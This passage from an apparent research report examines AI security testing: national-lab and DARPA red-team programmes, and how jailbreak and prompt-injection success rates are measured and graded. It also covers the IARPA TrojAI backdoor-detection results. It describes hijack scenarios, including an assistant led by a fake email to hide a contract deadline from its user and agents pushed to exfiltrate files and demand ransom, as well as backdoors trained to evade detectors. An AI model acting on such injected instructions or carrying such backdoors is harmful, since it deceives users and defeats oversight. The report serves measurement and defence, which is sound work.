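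The centre officially opened in September 2023, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* sets out its mandate: to study vulnerabilities and threats, develop ways to test AI products, produce reports with industry and national security agencies, and inform policymakers and the public. Its partners at the launch included the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the science and technology arm of the Department of Homeland Security. It began with four domains:

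- cybersecurity
- biometrics, such as face recognition
- geospatial intelligence, which includes the analysis of satellite images
- nuclear nonproliferation

Its work now also covers drones, other autonomous vehicles, and models small enough to run on microcontrollers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes "end-to-end" assessments that cover hardware, software, data supply chains, connections between computers and physical equipment, and human processes. As described, this is broader than Sandia's method, which leaves much of the surrounding system to the accompanying cybersecurity assessment. The centre can also test AI-based cyber defences on a range that simulates large networks and malware.

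The centre's public work is mostly about models. *Lantern* describes an interactive workbench for finding a model's adversarial vulnerabilities, and the centre's researchers have also built Photon, a tool that uses a supercomputer to automate attacks on models. In the 2024 interview, Begoli mentioned shirts with a logo that confuses face-recognition systems, and malware that an AI detector accepts as harmless. These demonstrations show that such attacks can work in a laboratory, but not how a particular deployed product would perform.

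No end-to-end assessment of a named system, or step-by-step procedure for carrying one out, appears to be public. The centre's clients may have good reasons for secrecy, since a report on a flaw they can only partly patch would help attackers. But outsiders cannot check the laboratory's claim that its assessments provide insights no other centre can match.

### DARPA's operational red team

DARPA announced its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme in March 2025. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers have demonstrated many attacks, but mostly in settings where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. A real attacker must first gain access, then contend with weather, changing light and moving targets.

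DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks could achieve in practice. This is reasonable for a single attack, but a combination of attacks might do more damage than the laboratory results for any one of them suggest. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says that researchers haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks.

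SABER's red team brings together specialists in physical objects, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare (interference with signals and sensors). Outside contractors develop the techniques and combine them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Separate "blue teams" supply the vehicles and drones.

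The red team may use any of these routes, provided that it affects the system through its AI components. For example, it may not take over a vehicle's steering directly. This restriction makes it easier to identify the risk that comes from AI, but SABER will not measure the total risk to a vehicle. If traditional threats frequently dominate, as the National Academies' chapter says, SABER could leave out the larger part of that risk.

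The programme is due to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages:

1. For four months, officials finalise the plans and experiments.
2. For nine months, the red team attacks an autonomous ground vehicle, trying to reduce its average speed as it crosses rough terrain.
3. For another nine months, it attacks an autonomous drone with rotors, trying to make its missions fail.
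4. In the remaining time, the participants review the lessons and document the procedures.

Each exercise includes four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing techniques, which gives a baseline for the others. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to potential contractors, defines the red team's effectiveness as

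R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ add to one. R increases as attacks become more damaging, or faster or cheaper to produce. DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10, 20 and 40 percent in the second, third and fourth experiments.

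Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the red team then halves the time and the cost without slowing the vehicle further, R rises to 3 and easily exceeds the final target. Cheaper attacks matter, but a commander would need to see P, T and C separately to know what had improved.

Bastian also calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become more effective, so a low value would mean a high risk. For drones, the presentation uses the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, R would then fall when more missions failed, so DARPA presumably means the success rate under attack.

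DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the agency will vary the red team's access from white-box to black-box and "hidden-box". This could show how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge. The programme does not cover generative models, so its results will be of little direct use to a company with a mail assistant. It also does not develop defences, though the red team will share its findings with the blue teams.

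DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but contracts came later. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Neither announcement contains results. If the 24 months began in February, the vehicle exercise would end in February 2027 and the drone exercise in November 2027. Even then, the public may learn little, because participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

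### Other national laboratories

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has taken a more standardised approach with the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which it and the Department of Energy launched in April 2026 for models used in the energy sector. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), electricity companies and their suppliers can upload a model, run various attacks on it and compare it with others. The testbed measures how easily someone can manipulate a model or extract information from it, and estimates the effects on energy applications. But a utility that uploads only its model leaves the model's permissions and the software around it untested. The announcement includes no results for any model.

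Sandia National Laboratories also lists a pilot with Livermore in which a team worked with the US AI Safety Institute to test a large language model for biosafety risks. Sandia describes the pilot as successful but gives no findings.

### Access, repeatability and publication

| | Sandia's method | Oak Ridge's centre | DARPA's SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Infrastructure, attacks on the model and performance in the field | Hardware, software, data supply chains, physical connections and human processes | AI components of ground vehicles and drones, excluding generative models |
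| Access | Ideally includes the training data and design history | No published requirements | Varies between experiments; the red team must gain entry itself |
| Repeatability | Reports should allow others to repeat the tests, but ratings depend on judgement | Tools for repeated tests of models; no public procedure for systems | A baseline, repeated experiments and a common score |
| Publication | The method, but no completed assessment | Tools and demonstrations, but no completed system assessment | The design, but no results so far |

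Sandia's assessors want as much information about a system as possible so that they overlook fewer vulnerabilities, while DARPA restricts information in some experiments to find out what an adversary could achieve without it. A failed black-box attack is only weak evidence that a system is safe. When a team with every design document succeeds, the result may make the immediate danger look greater than it is. An organisation that has the resources for both kinds of assessment would learn more by doing both.

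SABER's repeated experiments will also be better for measuring the red team's progress than for comparing products. The red team is supposed to improve its attacks with each experiment, so if a second vehicle did worse than the first, the cause could be the vehicle or the newer attacks. To compare the two vehicles, DARPA would have to run the same attacks on both, as Livermore's testbed does with models.

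## What have large-scale tests found, and what do their success rates mean?

Several organisations now run similar attacks against many models and publish how often the attacks work. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal. Published rates range from zero to nearly 100 percent, and much of that spread comes from how the testers counted.

A large number of attempts is not informative by itself. *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, a release from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes an automated attack tool called Photon. The tool tries attacks from the scientific literature on a model, then refines the ones that work while it keeps looking for new weaknesses. Many attack programs run in parallel and share their results, and the cycle ends when the model's performance stops getting worse. Photon runs 60,000 jailbreak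 prompts an hour and keeps 1,920 graphics processors (GPUs) more than 95 percent busy. The laboratory says human red teams could need years to do as much. These figures describe the speed of the search, but the release does not give the rate of weaknesses found or name any model that Photon tested.

### From one try to many

Since the same attack can fail on one try and succeed on the next, the number of tries matters. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

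1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 10 percent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 63 percent in 100 and over 99 percent in 500. Someone who can email every employee of a large company can easily make 500 attempts.

Similar arithmetic applies to a test in which no try succeeds. Suppose 60,000 independent tries all fail. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that would leave a 5 percent chance of this result, the tester sets (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ equal to 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/60,000, or 0.005 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Even if real uses are just like the tests, this still allows a rate of 50 successes per million uses.

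In real tests, the chance of success is seldom the same for every task and every attempt. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using injected instructions to try to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57 percent on a single attempt and 80 percent after 25 attempts at each task. If every attempt at every task had had a 57 percent chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100 percent.

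The most likely reason for the gap is that the tasks differed. An average success rate of 1 percent can mean that 1 in 100 attempts succeeds against every target, or that every attempt succeeds against 1 target in 100 and none succeeds against the others. Over 100 attempts per target, the average chance of at least one success rises to 63 percent in the first case but stays at 1 percent in the second. The formula therefore has to be applied to each target separately, which readers cannot do if a tester publishes only the average.

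Anthropic's system card of February 2026, which reports the company's tests of a model, shows a similar pattern. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The single-attempt rate greatly understates a persistent attacker's chance of success, but applying the formula to that rate would overstate it.

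An average success rate also counts every task equally, even though some are more harmful than others. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an unknown person to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high rate on the harmless email.

### Attackers who adapt

Both calculations assume that the attack stays the same, but a real attacker learns from failure. If each failed email suggests a better one, p rises with each try and 63 percent is too low. The bound of 0.005 percent applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the tests, and an attacker can look elsewhere. If one message in a trillion would hijack an assistant, random testing would almost never find it, but a search guided by the assistant's responses might. Photon's prompts are also not independent,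 because it uses earlier results to choose later ones.

CAISI measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are adapted to a specific model. It tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted hijacking better than most models of its time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tested them on another. The best of these succeeded 81 percent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for. The model is long obsolete, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust a low success rate based only on old attacks.

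CAISI now reports the two kinds of test separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The test agents worked with invented emails, calendars and documents. For each model, task and type of data, CAISI selected the most successful of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that chance successes during selection would not inflate the results. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

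In the other test, an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. The test covered only one malicious task and one type of data, with five runs, so it supports a rough ranking at most. Even so, it is better evidence of how a model would fare against a determined attacker than the perfect score is.

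The same assessment shows how much a jailbreak result can depend on the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits as an agent and had no openly malicious purpose. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so prompting tests give only a lower bound on misuse.

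CAISI's earlier evaluation, in 2025, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found much larger differences. Public jailbreaks obtained harmful answers from the DeepSeek models in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models far more susceptible to hijacking. GLM-5.2's results suggest that this was a weakness of particular models, not of open-weight models in general.

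*Lantern*, by researchers at Oak Ridge, raises a related objection to averages. Papers on altered images usually report what share of thousands of altered pictures fooled the model. Someone who wants to evade face recognition has one picture to alter and can adjust the attack until it works, so the average is nearly irrelevant to them.

### Measuring effort

The UK's AI Security Institute avoids part of this problem by recording how long its experts take to break a system. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. It counts a jailbreak only if it reliably extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. By December 2025, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems across all its tests and had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

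The institute's reported 40-fold rise in jailbreaking effort comes from tests of two models on biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. For the later model, the institute's experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak.

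The institute found much less progress elsewhere. Some recent systems could be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, and a single system could be well defended on biology but weakly defended on other subjects. Systems complied with some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness, so more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

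Hours of expert time are easier to interpret than a percentage, because an operator can compare them with the time an attacker might spend. But they depend on who the experts are and what tools they have. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the hours a person would need are no longer a good measure of the effort an attack takes.

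### Two public competitions

Competitions attract many more attackers than an institute can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, for prizes worth $171,800. They tried to make agents leak private data, adopt harmful goals, produce banned content or take forbidden actions. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules on every kind of behaviour tested.

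Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly to the agent. This is a particular concern for assistants that read email from strangers.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One query was enough to break the rules on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten queries the figure approached 100 percent for most models. Because the attacks had all worked before, these rates measure how exposed the models were to someone with a good collection of attacks, rather than how hard the attacks were to find.

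A newer competition also required attackers to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attack succeeds only if the summary gives the user no sign that anything is wrong.

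The entrants found successful attacks on every model, but success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used ordinary software tools were more vulnerable overall (4.8 percent) than those that operated a computer through its screen (3.1 percent) or wrote code (2.5 percent). As in the UK institute's analysis, capability did not reliably predict robustness. The correlation was weak, and with so few models it could easily have been due to chance.

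The success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much one percentage can leave out. Only one attempt in 200 succeeded, but entrants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. A company choosing a model might reasonably care more about the second figure. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that entrants were running out of attacks.

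Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of 63 almost identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A buyer therefore gains some protection by choosing a robust model, but little by using two models in the hope that they will fail independently.

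The rules helped attackers in some ways. Entrants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger writing to the mail assistant would have to guess. Still, it seems too strong to call the rates an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents in a single turn, as Dziemian and colleagues do, because they average over all entrants, including beginners, and a small number of skilled entrants produced a large share of the successes. An expert with the same information could do better than the average.

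### Developers' own figures

System cards are more recent than most independent tests, but developers choose what to measure. VentureBeat reports that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31 percent of the time before safeguards engaged. With safeguards on, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.5 percent. It fell to zero across 129 test environments when Anthropic also turned off the model's "thinking", the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Finding no successful attacks in 129 environments is compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2.3 percent of similar ones, by the calculation used above for 60,000 failures.

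OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.963 for robustness against attacks the company already knew, down from 0.998 for the previous model. If the score is one minus the attack success rate, as VentureBeat describes it, that rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. These figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's, because Anthropic used an attacker that changed its approach in response to the model.

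Later documents report better resistance to prompt injection. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, as significantly more robust to prompt injection. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

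These claims are hard to combine into a trend because the tests change. The card for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 reports that the model resists prompt injection better than its predecessor, but Anthropic measured this partly with a new benchmark. The models also change quickly. By November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the figures for Opus 4.8 already described an older model.

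### What counts as a success

Testers disagree about what to count in both the numerator and the denominator of a success rate. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2 percent overall. But entrants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and dividing the same 8,648 successes by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8 percent. Similarly, the 2025 competition's totals imply that about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, but its published average is 12.7 percent, probably because that average is calculated by session and a session can contain several attempts.

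The definition of success matters just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16 percent of cases, but only about half of these also met the requirements for the final answer, such as hiding the attack. The 16 percent is the relevant figure for someone worried about a contract leaving the company, since the loss is the same whether or not the assistant reveals it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against attacks designed to get around them. Human attackers had to make an agent complete both the user's task and their own, while automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's task, so the human success rate is lower than it would have been under the rule for automated attacks.

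| Test | What the rate counts | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Attempts with attacks built for one model | Agent completes the malicious task | 81% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, competition | User sessions | Agent breaks a stated policy | 12.7% on average |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, selected attacks | Behaviours, with ten queries each | At least one query breaks the policy | Nearly 100% for most models |
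| Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts | Usually a harmful action and an answer that hides it | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Scenarios, with the best of 31 public attacks | Attack hijacks the agent | 0% for GLM-5.2 |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens comparing success rates measured in different ways to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. One of its examples is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The method with the higher rate had 392 tries per request and needed only one to work, while the other had a single try. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try would have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

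They also tested whether repeating a request could work without any jailbreak. They gave an old Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, 50 times each, with the model configured so that its answers varied a lot. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88 percent, although with a different grader. Some of the requests were barely harmful, such as one for advice on using adult dating apps. Answering these would not have broken any reasonable policy, so the measured success rate included some appropriate answers.

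### Errors by automated graders

With hundreds of thousands of attempts, people cannot read every answer, so testers often use another language model as the grader. Suppose an attack truly succeeds at a rate α. The grader recognises a share t of the true successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures. On average, the measured rate will be

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and a grader that is right 80 percent of the time on each. If the grader counts 90 percent of successful attacks and 30 percent of failed ones on the first system as successes, the measured rate is 60 percent. If it counts 76 percent and 16 percent on the second, the measured rate is 46 percent. The first system looks less safe only because the grader treats its answers differently. This has happened in practice. One study found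 that its graders often mistook a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Grader errors matter most when the true success rate is low. If 0.5 percent of attempts succeed, a grader that identifies every success but also marks 1 percent of failures as successes will produce a measured rate of about 1.5 percent, and two thirds of the successes it counts will be false.

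In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a program compared the agent's actions with the attacker's goal. This leaves little room for judgement, because actions are easier to check than text. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack counted only if the answer scored above 7. The organisers chose this threshold based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. In the 2025 competition, an automated grader made the first decision and government experts handled appeals. Appeals should have corrected many wrongly rejected attacks, but entrants had no reason to appeal when the grader wrongly accepted one.

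Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the grader's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. Statisticians can then correct the measured success rates if people have graded a good sample of the answers by hand.

### Repeating a test

Even with a perfect grader, a second team could get a different result. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. For the Claude and GPT families, the success rate on a rerun was 50 percent or more. A rate based on one run therefore needs enough attempts to average out chance, and a single successful attack may be hard to demonstrate again to the developer who has to fix it.

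The model may also have changed since it was tested. The 2025 competition included several models that developers had not yet released, and a company that offers a model over the internet can alter it or its safeguards at any time. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded parameters on its own servers, so others can test the same model. But CAISI warns that results might differ on Z.ai's service, which many customers use. Settings also affect results. Turning thinking off made Opus 4.8 more robust in Anthropic's test, while Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was more robust with thinking on.

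The largest obstacle is that organisers keep most successful attacks secret. Gray Swan published the software for its 2026 competition but only 95 of the attacks, all on the open-weight model Qwen, and none of these worked on any closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the two government institutes received all the attacks. CAISI's hijacking benchmark is also private. The secrecy is reasonable, since a public list would help criminals and let developers train their models to resist the listed attacks without becoming more robust to new ones. But outside researchers cannot check the grading, and the attacks they can obtain are the least likely to work on a leading model.

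Tests can sometimes be repeated even when their contents are secret. Gray Swan offers to run its full benchmark for others on request, and a government institute could rerun a stored set without releasing it. A harder problem is that a stored set becomes outdated as attackers adapt, so Dziemian and colleagues plan new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

New competitions keep the attacks current but make it difficult to measure progress. Attacks through outside data succeeded 27.1 percent of the time in 2025 and 3.2 percent in the newer competition. It is unclear how much of this drop came from safer agents, because the models, scenarios, entrants and denominators all differed, and the newer competition also required concealment. Rerunning old attacks biases the comparison in favour of newer models. Of the stored attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro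 and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, but some were in the set because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Organisers could reduce both problems by including a few older models and scenarios in every new competition. If the new entrants broke an unchanged model more often than previous entrants had, the attackers would have improved, and the organisers could allow for this when judging the newer models.

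## Can an assessor tell that a model carries a hidden backdoor?

Testers need an attack to try before they can measure its success rate. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because usually only the person who planted it knows the trigger. An assessor therefore has to look for traces of the backdoor in the model itself, often without the training data.

The longest public attempt to measure how well hidden backdoors can be detected is TrojAI, a programme announced in February 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA calls backdoors "trojans". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the programme's methods and results. One threat that worried the agency, according to its programme page, *TrojAI*, was that someone could train a system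 for telling soldiers from civilians so that it classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

### How the programme tested detectors

TrojAI addressed the case where a customer has a finished model but cannot see how the supplier trained it. NIST and three other test organisations, including Sandia, trained models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Research teams then wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and return the probability that it has a backdoor. The testers eventually produced 19,264 models, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

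Each round covered one kind of task. The testers published some models, with labels showing which ones they had altered, so that teams could develop their detectors. They withheld other models for testing. Teams uploaded their detectors to NIST, which ran them on the withheld models in isolated virtual machines and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST did not send the test models to the teams because people might then have solved the problem by hand, and IARPA wanted an automatic tool.

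Even with the models withheld, a team could gradually tune its detector to the test scores, deliberately or by accident, because it could submit one about every 12 hours. In most rounds, the testers checked for this with a further "holdout" set.

The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020, then covered text, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and reached large language models in 2024. The testers also published fewer labelled examples over time, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first round on language models. This made the later rounds more realistic, since a customer with one suspicious model seldom has hundreds of similar models whose history is known.

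The testers also had to make sure that the detectors were finding backdoors rather than other flaws. A badly trained classifier also makes consistent mistakes, and even a good one has adversarial examples, which can look much like triggers. The testers tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

### What the scores measure

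In the early rounds the main score was cross-entropy. If y is 1 for an altered model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability that the model is altered, the penalty for that model is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

and the score is the average penalty. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the early target was half of that. Confident mistakes are expensive. Answering 0.9 for a clean model costs 2.3, and answering 0.99 costs 4.6. Teams learned to keep their answers away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without finding any more backdoors.

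IARPA later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of altered models that a detector flags against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.9 doesn't mean that the detector is right about 90 percent of models, and an assessor judging a single model still has to choose a threshold.

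### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's parameters, or weights. In weight analysis, a program calculates statistics from the weights, such as their averages and extremes, without running the model. A second program learns which statistics go with a backdoor from models known to be clean or altered. Weight analysis is fast. The International Computer Science Institute's detector checked all the models in a round on PDF malware in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99.

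The order of the units inside a neural network is arbitrary, so two networks can behave identically with their weights in different places. Peraton's team therefore sorted the weights before comparing them. On classifiers of handwritten digits that had started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But on one type of image classifier in a TrojAI round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. Those models typically started from the same published network, so their weights were already aligned, and sorting discarded useful information about their positions. Detection is generally easier when the assessor has the original network, because the detection program can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed.

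Weight analysis gets harder as models grow. A large network has many parameters that its main task hardly needs, so an attacker can spread a backdoor thinly among them. Larger models also give the detector more statistics to analyse, so it needs more labelled examples, though fewer are likely to exist. Even when it flags a model, the detector returns only a probability, without a trigger that the customer could test or show to the supplier.

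### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the behaviour it causes. For an image classifier, a program searches for a small patch that makes the model give the same wrong label to many different pictures. It starts with an arbitrary patch and repeatedly adjusts it using the model's gradients, which measure how each change would affect the output. A label is suspicious if a very small patch is enough to produce it while the other labels need large ones. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models became larger.

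The search can take a long time because the program may have to try every label. It takes even longer for object detectors, since they label many regions of each picture. In the August 2022 round, several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, while the time limit was ten minutes. A team including Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by quickly discarding unpromising regions and labels.

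Text poses a different problem because a program cannot change a word gradually, the way it can brighten a pixel. The Purdue team replaced each unknown word with a list of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary, which the program can adjust gradually. Their tool found likely trigger words and checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. It achieved an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

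The method relies on the trigger being small and working consistently. It can miss a backdoor with several triggers for the same label, or one whose trigger looks like ordinary data. Researchers at Indiana University showed that attackers can also train a backdoor so that gradient-based searches no longer find it, while the attack remains effective.

### Results by round

The table gives AUCs that the teams reported for selected rounds. The last column includes some methods that look for signs of a trigger without reconstructing it. A dash means the final report's summary of that family gives no figure for the round.

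| Round | Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | – | 0.95 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Playing a simple game | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detecting Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
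| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text (large language models) | – | 1.00 |

These are good results for models that the testers designed to be difficult, but results did not improve steadily from round to round. Both families did much worse on network traffic than they had on Android malware three months earlier. In August 2024, no detector met the test team's usual standard in a round on Windows malware, and the five best averaged an AUC of 0.72. In October 2024, every detector in a second round on language models scored below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, so a program that answered 0.5 every time would have done better.

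Detection also depended on choices an attacker controls. In the September 2022 image round, some triggers were filters applied to the whole picture. Detectors were more than 20 percentage points less accurate on altered models that used only local patches. They also correctly judged 76 percent of models that distinguished fewer than 15 classes, compared with 87 percent of the others.

NIST's analysts warn against reading too much into such patterns. In one image round, they counted about 900 million possible combinations of the settings they were studying but had results for only about 300 models. Some patterns also reversed. Detectors in February 2021 did worse on less accurate models, while those in September 2022 did worse on more accurate ones.

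### Detectors that learned the test

A detector trained on labelled models can overfit by memorising peculiarities of those models. In the February 2021 round, a team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the published models and poorly on the withheld ones. The team's next detector did worse on the published models but better on the withheld ones, and met the target. The testers found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set, since test scores were not much better than scores on the holdout models.

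Detectors that passed the withheld test did not always work well on models from other rounds. The testers ran detectors from three successive image rounds on the models from all three, although the rounds had the same task and were only months apart. A detector from ARM and the University of California, San Diego did well in its own round and poorly in the other two. SRI International's detectors for the last of the three rounds did not work well on models from the earlier ones. The Perspecta team's later detectors did better, with good results in two rounds and reasonable results in the other.

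Adapting detectors to another kind of data was harder still. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt it even when the basic idea stayed the same. Detectors had some success when the new setting was similar to the old one. SRI built a detector for agents in a game where they must avoid lava, and without any tuning it reached an AUC of 0.98 on a version with randomised surroundings. An assessor can therefore put some trust in a detector tested on closely similar models, but a high score on another type of model is weak evidence that the detector will work.

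### Why language models are harder

The perfect scores in April 2024 came from a round with only 12 test models, in which each backdoor trigger made the model produce one fixed sentence. This let the Purdue team's detector, BAIT, search for the sentence instead of the trigger. It tried each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checked whether the model continued in the same way, with high confidence, after many unrelated prompts. A clean model's continuation would normally depend on the prompt.

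A backdoor could make a model write insecure code or stop it from refusing harmful requests, and in either case the output would vary. The trigger can also be a topic instead of a phrase, so there is no particular string to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks and the enormous number of possible texts make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large models. The October 2024 results support this for the detectors of the time.

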